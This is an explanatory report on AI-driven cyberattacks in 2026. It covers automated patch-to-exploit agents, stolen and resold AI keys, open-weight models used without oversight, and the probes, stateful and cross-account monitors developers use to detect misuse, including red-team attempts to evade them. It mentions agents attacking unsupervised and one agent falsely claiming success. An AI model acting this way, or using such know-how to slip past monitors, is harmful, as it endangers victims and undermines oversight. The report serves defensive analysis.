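Attackers have long compared the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixed, then attacked organisations that were slow to update. In a new edition of its tracker, published on November 16, 2026 and subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", Google Threat Intelligence Group described a case in which an attacker had automated this work.

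*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program that Google's researchers named exploit_agent and found on a server its operator had left exposed. The program continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It used several leading commercial models as well as models on the attacker's own machines, so no single AI developer could have seen all of its work.

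The server also contained data from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and a script that removed back doors left by rival attackers. Judging by the victim data, the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code, and has not named a group or a state.

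This is better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic had for GTG-1002, because Google could examine the program itself instead of inferring from the speed of the requests how much humans had done. The same server held victims' data, so the system was probably more than an experiment.

However, the case is narrower than some of the coverage implies. Otto writes that Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google refers to attackers who managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers finding a flaw and breaking in. It doesn't cover choosing French websites, searching a victim's network after the break-in or deciding what to do with the stolen data. A person also had to set up the system and supply its API keys, since one of the Russian comments gives instructions for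 doing so.

exploit_agent worked on flaws that the software's maker had already found and fixed. These are easier to exploit than zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, because the patch helps reveal the flaw. Google had been watching for fully autonomous systems that discover and exploit zero-days but, according to CyberInsider, had not seen attackers run one as of September. Riley adds that Google thinks attackers may find exploiting patched flaws more efficient than hunting for zero-days.

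Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

Organisations that take weeks to install patches are the most exposed to this kind of attack. Riley cites two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, another security firm was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. In one victim's network, they gained the highest level of control within minutes.

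But automated exploits often fail. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language many websites use, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An agent that can test its own exploit has an advantage over a person who publishes a model's first attempt, because it can discard failures and try again.

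### How little skill an attacker needs

GTG-50029, a single attacker, broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The attacker ran the month-long campaign using stolen AI keys. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious intruders.

The activist's lack of skill is less certain than the results. The campaign involved a custom scanning program, an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and a search engine for tens of millions of records. The activist also planted malicious code in a victim's backups so that restoring the website would infect it again. Claude did much of the programming, but the activist still had to decide that poisoned backups or a public search engine would be useful. Anthropic does not say what the activist could do without AI. Determination, moderate skill and a month of time might explain part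 of the success.

The GTG-50014 affiliates provide stronger evidence that attackers can now manage without expertise, because they often did not understand the systems they stole from. They were also careless. The French speaker who searched 1.8 million apps for exposed credentials left several of their own exposed, along with the address of the server they worked from. An experienced attacker would probably have avoided that mistake.

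Another group, a Chinese-speaking espionage operation known as GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. It took bulk student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic believes that the operators probably live in Changsha, and it identified two of them as computing undergraduates, though one had already interned at a security company and was interviewing elsewhere for a job in offensive hacking.

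GTG-10007's agents also searched around the clock, sometimes unattended, for zero-days in security products and network equipment. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible findings. This kind of research usually takes years of training, so the agents may have helped the students most with this work. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers were using in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with attackers using AI to find flaws, but the count does not show how they found them.

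### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own software for coordinating agents. Later attackers can often download similar software, because programmers have published frameworks in which several agents search a system for flaws and test the flaws they find. These frameworks are intended for security professionals who have the system owner's permission.

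Anthropic found that both GTG-50029 and GTG-50020, the criminal who stole keys from an AI vendor's testing system, used public frameworks. In May, Google reported that a suspected Chinese group had used such frameworks against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. By November, Google had also seen one used in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector, and a customised version of another used to scan organisations across Asia. CERT-In has linked several of these frameworks to attacks on Indian financial firms. At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published guidance for organisations facing intruders who use these tools.

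Anthropic sees what attackers ask its models to do, Mandiant investigates victims' networks, and CERT-In deals with attacks on Indian organisations. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence of the frameworks' spread than Anthropic's cases alone.

Riley reports that attackers were using the public frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion, not whole intrusions, and that agents left to run without restriction leave conspicuous traces that make them easier to detect. In September, Google described a Chinese-linked espionage group that had tried but not managed to build a custom agent that would study a target and choose its own next actions.

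Public frameworks also make it harder to identify an attacker. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated, many-sided operation as a sign of a government or a well-funded gang. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable clue, because an individual and a state can now run similar software. Investigators learn more about attackers from their intent than from the quality of their code. For example, GTG-20006 stole a drone company's technical files, and GTG-50014 demanded ransoms.

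### What people still decided

Most of the disclosed attacks would look familiar to anyone who investigated break-ins ten years ago. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The undocumented WordPress flaw and GTG-10007's research can fit that description, because a newly discovered flaw can belong to a very old type, such as a login check that an attacker can avoid. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers seven incidents involving agents and three attackers, and traces them all to weak or badly configured logins. One was a campaign in Taiwan that took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable sells software that finds such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to emphasise them, but its conclusion agrees with Anthropic's account of how GTG-50014 usually got in.

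People were less involved in the middle of these operations than in GTG-1002's a year earlier, when a person approved the move from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Both exploit_agent and one of GTG-50020's systems, which tested and attacked live websites unsupervised, made that move without human approval. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Those tasks take much less time than the intrusion, so attackers gain less by automating them. They also depend on what the attacker wants, which an agent can't work out from the victim's network.

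Anthropic cautions that the most autonomous attacks are not necessarily the most harmful. It says a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report. GTG-20006's operators made each targeting decision themselves and took hundreds of thousands of identity records from one government authority. exploit_agent could break into websites with less human involvement, but the harm it did is unknown. The harm from a single intrusion depends largely on what the compromised system holds and what it can control.

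Autonomy has a larger effect on the number of attacks. Because each attempt costs less while the possible reward stays about the same, Anthropic expects attackers to go after more targets and give each one less attention.

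## Whose AI access do attackers use?

Attackers often run their agents using someone else's access to an AI model. Some steal a customer's API key. Others open accounts under false names, buy cheap access from a reseller, or download a model and run it themselves. How they get access determines how much the AI developer can see and whether closing an account helps. Closing an account whose key was stolen, for example, also cuts off the customer.

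### Why a stolen key is worth having

Anthropic lists three things that a criminal gains from a stolen AI credential: loot, compute and cover.

Attackers can resell the AI keys they steal. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on criminal forums, although many people on those forums needed help with basic setup.

An agent that works for hours can send thousands of requests to a model, and the model's developer bills the key's owner for the processing. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by Okta, a company that sells login systems, mentions an organisation that faced a bill of nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and a software architect who got an unexpected bill for $25,000.

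Using someone else's account gives an attacker cover because the developer's records show the attack under the owner's name. So the developer first suspects a paying customer, who may have used the service normally for years.

Criminals also steal session tokens, which let them skip both the password and any second check. Okta examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers and that criminals gave away on August 2, 2026 to advertise their paid collections. The data included 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of them unexpired, from about 7 percent of the computers. It also included 24 working API keys for four other AI services. Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related session tokens, but that count includes Google logins, which give access to all of Google's services.

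### Three weeks on one key, a month on many

The GTG-50014 criminals usually began their large data thefts with a stolen credential, and they took keys to AI services during several of their intrusions. They used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe a digital identity company, continue an attack on a nonprofit and work on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the key's owner noticed the charges, or how long the activity ran before its staff connected it to the group.

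GTG-50029, the activist who targeted European political parties, relied entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software switched between them, mixing the attack traffic with each owner's normal traffic. Each owner's bill would have shown only part of the campaign, so Anthropic had to link requests from unrelated customers to see all of it.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the AI developer can read the requests as easily as anyone else's but doesn't know who sent them. Revoking the key stops the attacker from using it and leaves the owner's account intact, but an attacker with more stolen keys will switch to another.

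### Raids on AI companies

Companies that build products on other firms' models often hold keys from several AI developers. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, had previously stolen from hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those thefts, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

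Once the criminal had the vendor's production keys for several developers' models, the operation automatically switched to those keys and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. The vendor was therefore paying for part of the attack on itself. A second campaign from the same servers used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not report how many of them lost keys.

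GTG-50020's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to that model and all of them failed, although the vendor's controls on its ordinary keys did not hold. Other groups have pursued restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and programmes that give trusted users early access.

Software that many AI companies share is another weak point. In early 2026, criminals planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to several developers' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose a considerable number of AI keys.

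GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which malware stayed on victims' computers and collected their new logins after they reset the old ones. In such cases, revoking the stolen logins does little good until someone removes the malware.

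### Attack tools that need someone else's model

Two security companies reported in October 2026 on attack tools built to run at other people's expense. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking agent that Bitsight found for sale on a restricted criminal forum. The seller provides no model, so buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings across 199 systems, which Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys solely to run such tools.

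The second tool looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the tool's operators sent it their complete instructions. They instructed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

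Symantec and Bitsight both sell security products and benefit when customers worry about such tools. Symantec has the better evidence, since its decoy captured the attackers' instructions, whereas Bitsight's figures come from a criminal's advertisement. But the decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the attackers wanted but not how well the tool works. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people or programs looking for usable models, keys and configuration files, so that total is a poor estimate of the number of attacks.

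Sysdig, another security vendor, reported a separate case from June 2026 in which an attacker used an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Many of these servers may be too weak to direct an attack.

If the owner left open a gateway to a paid commercial account, the developer receives the attacker's requests under the owner's name, as with a stolen key. If the server runs a downloaded model, only its owner could see the requests, and someone who left a server open by accident is probably not reading its logs. The developer also has no account to close, and the attack stops only when the owner secures the server.

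### Accounts in false names

Attackers also open their own accounts with invented identities. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two Chinese-linked groups that did this or tried to. One tried to use a program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The other pooled accounts from several AI developers behind a relay, a program that passes each request to one of the accounts. If one account is banned, the work continues on the others.

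The developer sees every request sent to its own models, but any one account shows only a fraction of the operation. Google says developers can still look for network traces that relays leave. Banning a fake account is an easier decision than cutting off a stolen key because it harms no innocent customer, but the ban's effect may not last.

The clearest example comes from a different kind of abuse. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because all three companies used the same suppliers.

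Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all its accounts together. It can also require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* says the check Anthropic announced in April 2026 involves a government identity document and a live selfie. The check makes each fake account more expensive, but determined criminals may still get through. GTG-50020 had already defeated identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and kept the verified accounts for later use.

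### Resellers

Some resellers buy stolen keys, and others register accounts to collect the free credits that cloud companies offer new customers. Okta studied a reseller that pooled such accounts and charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price for Claude. A status page that its operators accidentally left open showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

Many users of these services are not attackers. Users in China often cannot buy American models directly, and others want a lower price. But resellers also help attackers by making an agent cheap to run and hiding who runs it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven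 attacks*).

The AI developer sees many customers' requests mixed together under the reseller's account. It may be able to pick out the malicious requests, but it cannot easily tell which customer sent them. If the developer bans the account, the attacker and everyone else using it lose access until the reseller switches to another account. The reseller can read everything its customers send and may save or sell it. Resellers also cheat their customers, sometimes by supplying a weaker model than advertised.

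### Models that no developer can watch

Some AI companies publish their models for anyone to download. An attacker who runs one on a rented server never contacts its developer, so nobody checks or records the requests or closes the account. Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found mentions of downloadable models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Pogorelec adds that members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and that some people remove a model's safety training themselves.

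Forum posts show interest more than use, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) provides evidence from attackers' own installations. ARTEX is a public attack framework that criminals and others have used since at least August 2026. It has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Chinese alternatives. Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled installations, with DeepSeek's Flash family well ahead of the others. The FBI says this is because these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the work as security testing.

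A developer may still see some of this activity. DeepSeek, for example, also sells access to its models through its own service, where it could read requests and close accounts. If an attacker downloads the model instead, DeepSeek can do neither, and it cannot take the copy back.

ARTEX's creator, who said it was meant for authorised testing, withdrew the download on October 8 after reports of abuse. This achieved little because copies and modified versions kept circulating. In early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

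Investigators of such attacks have to rely on the targets' records and the attackers' mistakes. Google, for example, could examine exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed. The targets' records may be useful for now. The NCSC finds current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter.

Downloadable models have not replaced commercial ones. exploit_agent used both kinds, and GTG-50020 tried a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, which it probably would not have done if a free download had been just as good. But safeguards do push some users to other models. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

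### What owners and developers can do

Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials that run their businesses. Bitsight gives similar advice and tells companies to scan for their own exposed keys. A company that finds a leaked key can revoke and replace it, ideally before an attacker uses it.

Other measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen key before anyone notices the theft. Okta notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers let customers set a usage limit on each key. This would have reduced the six-figure bills, but a thief can still do harm below the limit, under the owner's name. Owners can also restrict some keys to approved network addresses, which makes a copied key useless on the thief's own computer. This protects against both large bills and misuse under the owner's name, unless the thief is already inside the owner's network.

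When some AI developers detect stolen access, they now log affected users out and remove their stored payment cards to stop further charges. Okta wants developers to go further by replacing credentials that never expire with short-lived tokens that give each program only the permissions it needs. Okta sells products that do this, but its reasoning is sound. GTG-50014 used one key for three weeks, which would have been much harder if the key had expired within hours.

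Anthropic stresses that the thieves took every key in these cases from customers and never breached its systems. Customers have to protect their keys, but AI developers decide what kinds of credentials to offer and how long they last. Browser makers can also help with stolen session tokens. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can tie a token to one device so that a stolen copy won't work on another, but only for websites that add support.

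## How do AI developers detect misuse when each request looks ordinary?

An attacker may use a false name or a stolen API key, so an AI developer has to judge an account largely by its activity. This is hard because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it finds is in this zone.

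In one OpenAI case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware author's plainly malicious requests, so the author mostly obtained pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. Someone writing a password manager might ask for some of the same pieces. The accounts' history was more revealing than any single request, because the author kept returning to the same code across conversations. OpenAI read this as a sign of continuing development, not occasional testing. It says it therefore looks for patterns in how threat actors behave instead of judging interactions one by one.

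### Checks on single requests

Detection usually starts with software that checks each request or reply as it passes. This software can be a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories such as allowed and prohibited, or a general-purpose language model that sorts text according to a written policy. Either way, a second model has to process the text, which takes time and money, and this adds up when an agent takes hundreds of steps in one job.

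A probe takes less computing power because it reuses calculations the main model has already done. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers encode information the model has computed about the text so far. A probe is a small detector trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns in the activations that tend to accompany harmful requests. It can produce a new score after every token, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing its answer.

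*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for a new message takes account of earlier ones. It has about 350,000 parameters, against roughly 500 billion in Beam. The researchers trained it on more than 52,000 conversations, mostly long agent sessions, split into over a million pieces that a language model had each labelled as harmful or harmless.

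The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful pieces and wrongly flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model working from a written policy, caught 72.7 percent of the harmful pieces. Running the probe on an extra chip reduced Beam's output by only 0.6 percent when 64 people used it at once.

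These results are weaker evidence about the gray zone than they seem, because the 93.1 percent covers the clearer cases. The labelling model left a piece unlabelled when it could not reach a clear verdict, and the researchers excluded those pieces from the scoring.

The probe also raised false alarms more often on cybersecurity questions than on ordinary coding. At the same setting, it flagged 5.73 percent of 750 harmless security questions but 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. That is about ten times the rate, even though each question was a single request and some of the coding sessions were very long. People who work in cyber defence are therefore the most likely to set off a cyber-misuse detector by mistake. Kimi K3 flagged only 2.93 percent of the same harmless questions and caught nearly as many harmful ones as the probe did.

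Developers can combine the two methods by having a probe scan every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Researchers at Anthropic and Google have published such designs, and OpenAI's researchers have published a probe design. Guru and colleagues write that, in practice, Anthropic uses both classifiers and probes, and that its most capable models block some prohibited requests in real time. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans as measures against misuse of Gemini. OpenAI also runs automated checks on individual interactions, including for business customers whose data it does not keep.

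Such checks work best when the harm is visible in the exchange itself, as in a request for ransomware, and poorly when the incriminating context is in a different conversation.

### Following one account over time

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question has an innocent explanation, but together they could be preparation for an attack. They could also come from the company's own security team, so even the full sequence may not show whether an attack is being planned.

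Researchers call a defence "stateful" if it keeps track of past interactions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic version, which stores a user's requests and the model's replies, assesses them together, and blocks the user once they point to misuse.

Anthropic is developing signals of this kind for agents. According to Guru and colleagues, they include long chains of steps that run without human involvement, an agent's own decisions to change direction during an operation, and the use of attack tools through MCP servers. Anthropic also considers the stage an operation has reached, because in its study of 832 banned accounts, the strongest marker of a high-risk actor was using Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network. But a company testing its own network with an agent would produce many of the same signals.

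*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first break each attack down into its parts. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model checks only the AI system's output and ticks off any parts it finds. Parts stay ticked, however many harmless sessions follow. Magnet flags the user once the inventory contains a set fraction of any one attack's parts.

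Magnet does not use the user's stated reasons because anyone can make them up, as GTG-1002's operators did. Isak and Dressman would track intent as a separate signal, which a developer could combine with the inventory.

They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and with one that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together. The test had 336 cases. Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of flags that are right, but their percentages fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, which makes it possible to work out the false alarms:

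| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | about 1.8% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | about 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 3.6% |

Looking across sessions caught far more attacks but also raised roughly twice as many false alarms. Magnet did only slightly better than the 20-message method, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. The harmless cases came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so the test does not measure how often Magnet would flag a professional tester who builds the same things with permission. It also covered only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has broken down in advance.

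### Linking accounts

Some operations use many accounts, so a developer also needs to work out which accounts are connected, for example by looking for details they share. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow periods, with each account apparently devoted to one technical task. In another case, somebody registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that other companies had reported as a source of phishing messages.

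Shared registration details are less useful when the attacker uses stolen keys, because the accounts really do belong to unrelated customers. The developer can then compare what the accounts are doing. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
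2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar content get similar numbers.
3. The system adds the conversation to the nearest existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If a request looks fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form one attack.

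The fourth step is expensive to run, but few requests reach it, and about 99 percent of traffic had almost no extra delay. The researchers tested the monitor by hiding simulated attacks among records of harmless coding and web-browsing agents. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 65.8 percent of the attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. At the same rate of false alarms, a monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 55 percent. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor caught between 81 and 87 percent, compared with 75 percent for the one that checked conversations separately.

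It also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier, which matters because the worst harm often comes near the end. In a two-month exercise, six people who could see how the monitor worked tried to evade it, and the researchers used the failures to improve it. They found that the monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, because people reuse similar wording across accounts.

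Brown and colleagues say that their method helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it, and that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. That is a serious limitation for a large AI service, where attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The test's harmless traffic also included little professional security work, which would be harder to distinguish from an attack.

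Anthropic and OpenAI say they need to link activity across accounts. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic uncovered GTG-1002 by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic has since traced GTG-50029's requests through several customers' keys. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that a check on one interaction can miss. Google has pointed to the network traces that relays leave.

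### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

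Now suppose a second check, independent of the first, looks only at the flagged accounts. It keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones:

| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| After the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

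The second check misses about nine more attackers, but it cuts the time investigators need to review flagged accounts from about 5,000 hours to about 93, assuming half an hour per account.

The 1 percent rate of false alarms is within the range of reported rates. Reflection AI's probe had a rate of 0.56 percent on ordinary coding sessions, while Brown and colleagues' monitor was at 1.47 percent and Magnet at about 3.6 percent. Even at 0.56 percent, a programmer who ran 200 sessions a year would have about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the probe's errors were random. A stricter threshold, which flagged only 0.09 percent of coding sessions, would reduce this chance, but the probe would then miss more attacks.

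The example also depends on the second check being independent of the first. If both checks use the same transcript, both will often wrongly flag the same security testers. If the second check let through 10 percent of the false alarms instead of 1 percent, only about 8 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. A second check is most useful if it draws on different evidence, such as who pays for the account or whether its network address has appeared in a known attack. Human investigators can bring in that kind of evidence.

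How many false alarms a developer can tolerate also depends on what it does with a flag. It can tolerate many if a flag only triggers a closer look by software, but far fewer if a flag closes an account.

### Human investigation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators respond to an alarm. They review the activity to find out what the user was doing and how, and try to identify who was behind it. If they confirm misuse, they ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers. OpenAI's case reports describe a similar process.

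Agent sessions can be too long to read in full. Half of the conversations Reflection AI used for training were longer than about 18,600 tokens (roughly 14,000 English words), and the longest was about 221,000 tokens (roughly 165,000 words). An operation that uses dozens of accounts could produce far more text than any single session.

Investigators can have an AI model summarise the material first. The model summarises each part of a session in a few lines, then combines these summaries into an overview of the session or the account. An investigator reads the overview and checks the original wherever something looks wrong. Anthropic says its staff relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. Guru and colleagues also worked from a written summary of each banned account, but they do not say whether a person or a model wrote it.

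Summaries can repeat errors in the transcript. A careless summary of GTG-1002's sessions, for example, could have presented the agent's false claims of success and the operators' cover story as facts. A model can also leave out the one odd request that would have caught an investigator's attention. Investigators still need to check important conclusions against the original records.

People can weigh context that software overlooks, but they too see only what passes through their own company's systems. OpenAI could not verify what the Russian-speaking malware author did with the code outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a propaganda operation against Japan's prime minister.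 The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### Tips from outside

Outside evidence can fill some of these gaps. Victims and security companies see the attack itself, and a victim knows whether it authorised a test.

OpenAI matched the Korean-language accounts to a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. It linked a set of Chinese-language accounts to groups that two other security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had described. The match to the Trellix report was only partial, because OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs used in the campaign Trellix described, and it could not independently confirm that the operators were North Korean.

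A tip can also start an investigation. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. That case was an influence campaign rather than a break-in, but a company that finds traces of an AI agent in its network could also report them to the developer. Developers learn from each other too. After Anthropic exposed one operation, OpenAI connected it to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before.

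Google and Microsoft have more of this evidence in-house than a company that only develops models. Google can use Mandiant's investigations, and Microsoft can use its own threat research, which covered the method GTG-20006 used in its hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

Tips often come late, because somebody has to notice the attack, work out that an AI model was involved and contact the right developer. A victim may see nothing that points to a particular model. Tips are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring, but they are useful as independent confirmation of what monitoring has found.

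### The privacy cost

A developer can compare today's requests with last week's only if it has kept last week's. This conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this arrangement because they handle other people's confidential information.

Anthropic restricted the arrangement on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, including when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The document argues that the company's classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together. Thirty days is long enough to cover an operation like GTG-50014's, which used one stolen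 key for three weeks. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could lose it business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Software does the first review. Anthropic says its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated flag. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter it. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that lets customers receive a record of staff access to their data.

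*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under the new rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would expose its private questions. The analysis also notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed exactly what counts as unsafe. Stored data can also end up in court. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data.

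#### Keeping the data with the customer

Both companies responded in the late summer of 2026 with plans to monitor data without holding it in readable form. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examine one interaction at a time. It previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across related interactions. The data would stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. If the system found a problem, OpenAI would learn the type and severity of the activity, but its staff would not see the content. The customer could investigate and appeal. OpenAI planned to begin rolling it out in September.

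Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers and due to become broadly available in the autumn. Customers could store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software would scan a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. It would send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff would review them. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

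According to the DeepLearning.AI analysis, a promise that employees cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. The developer's software still has to read the conversations, wherever they are stored. As of August, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit, so customers had to trust the design much as they had previously trusted the developer's staff.

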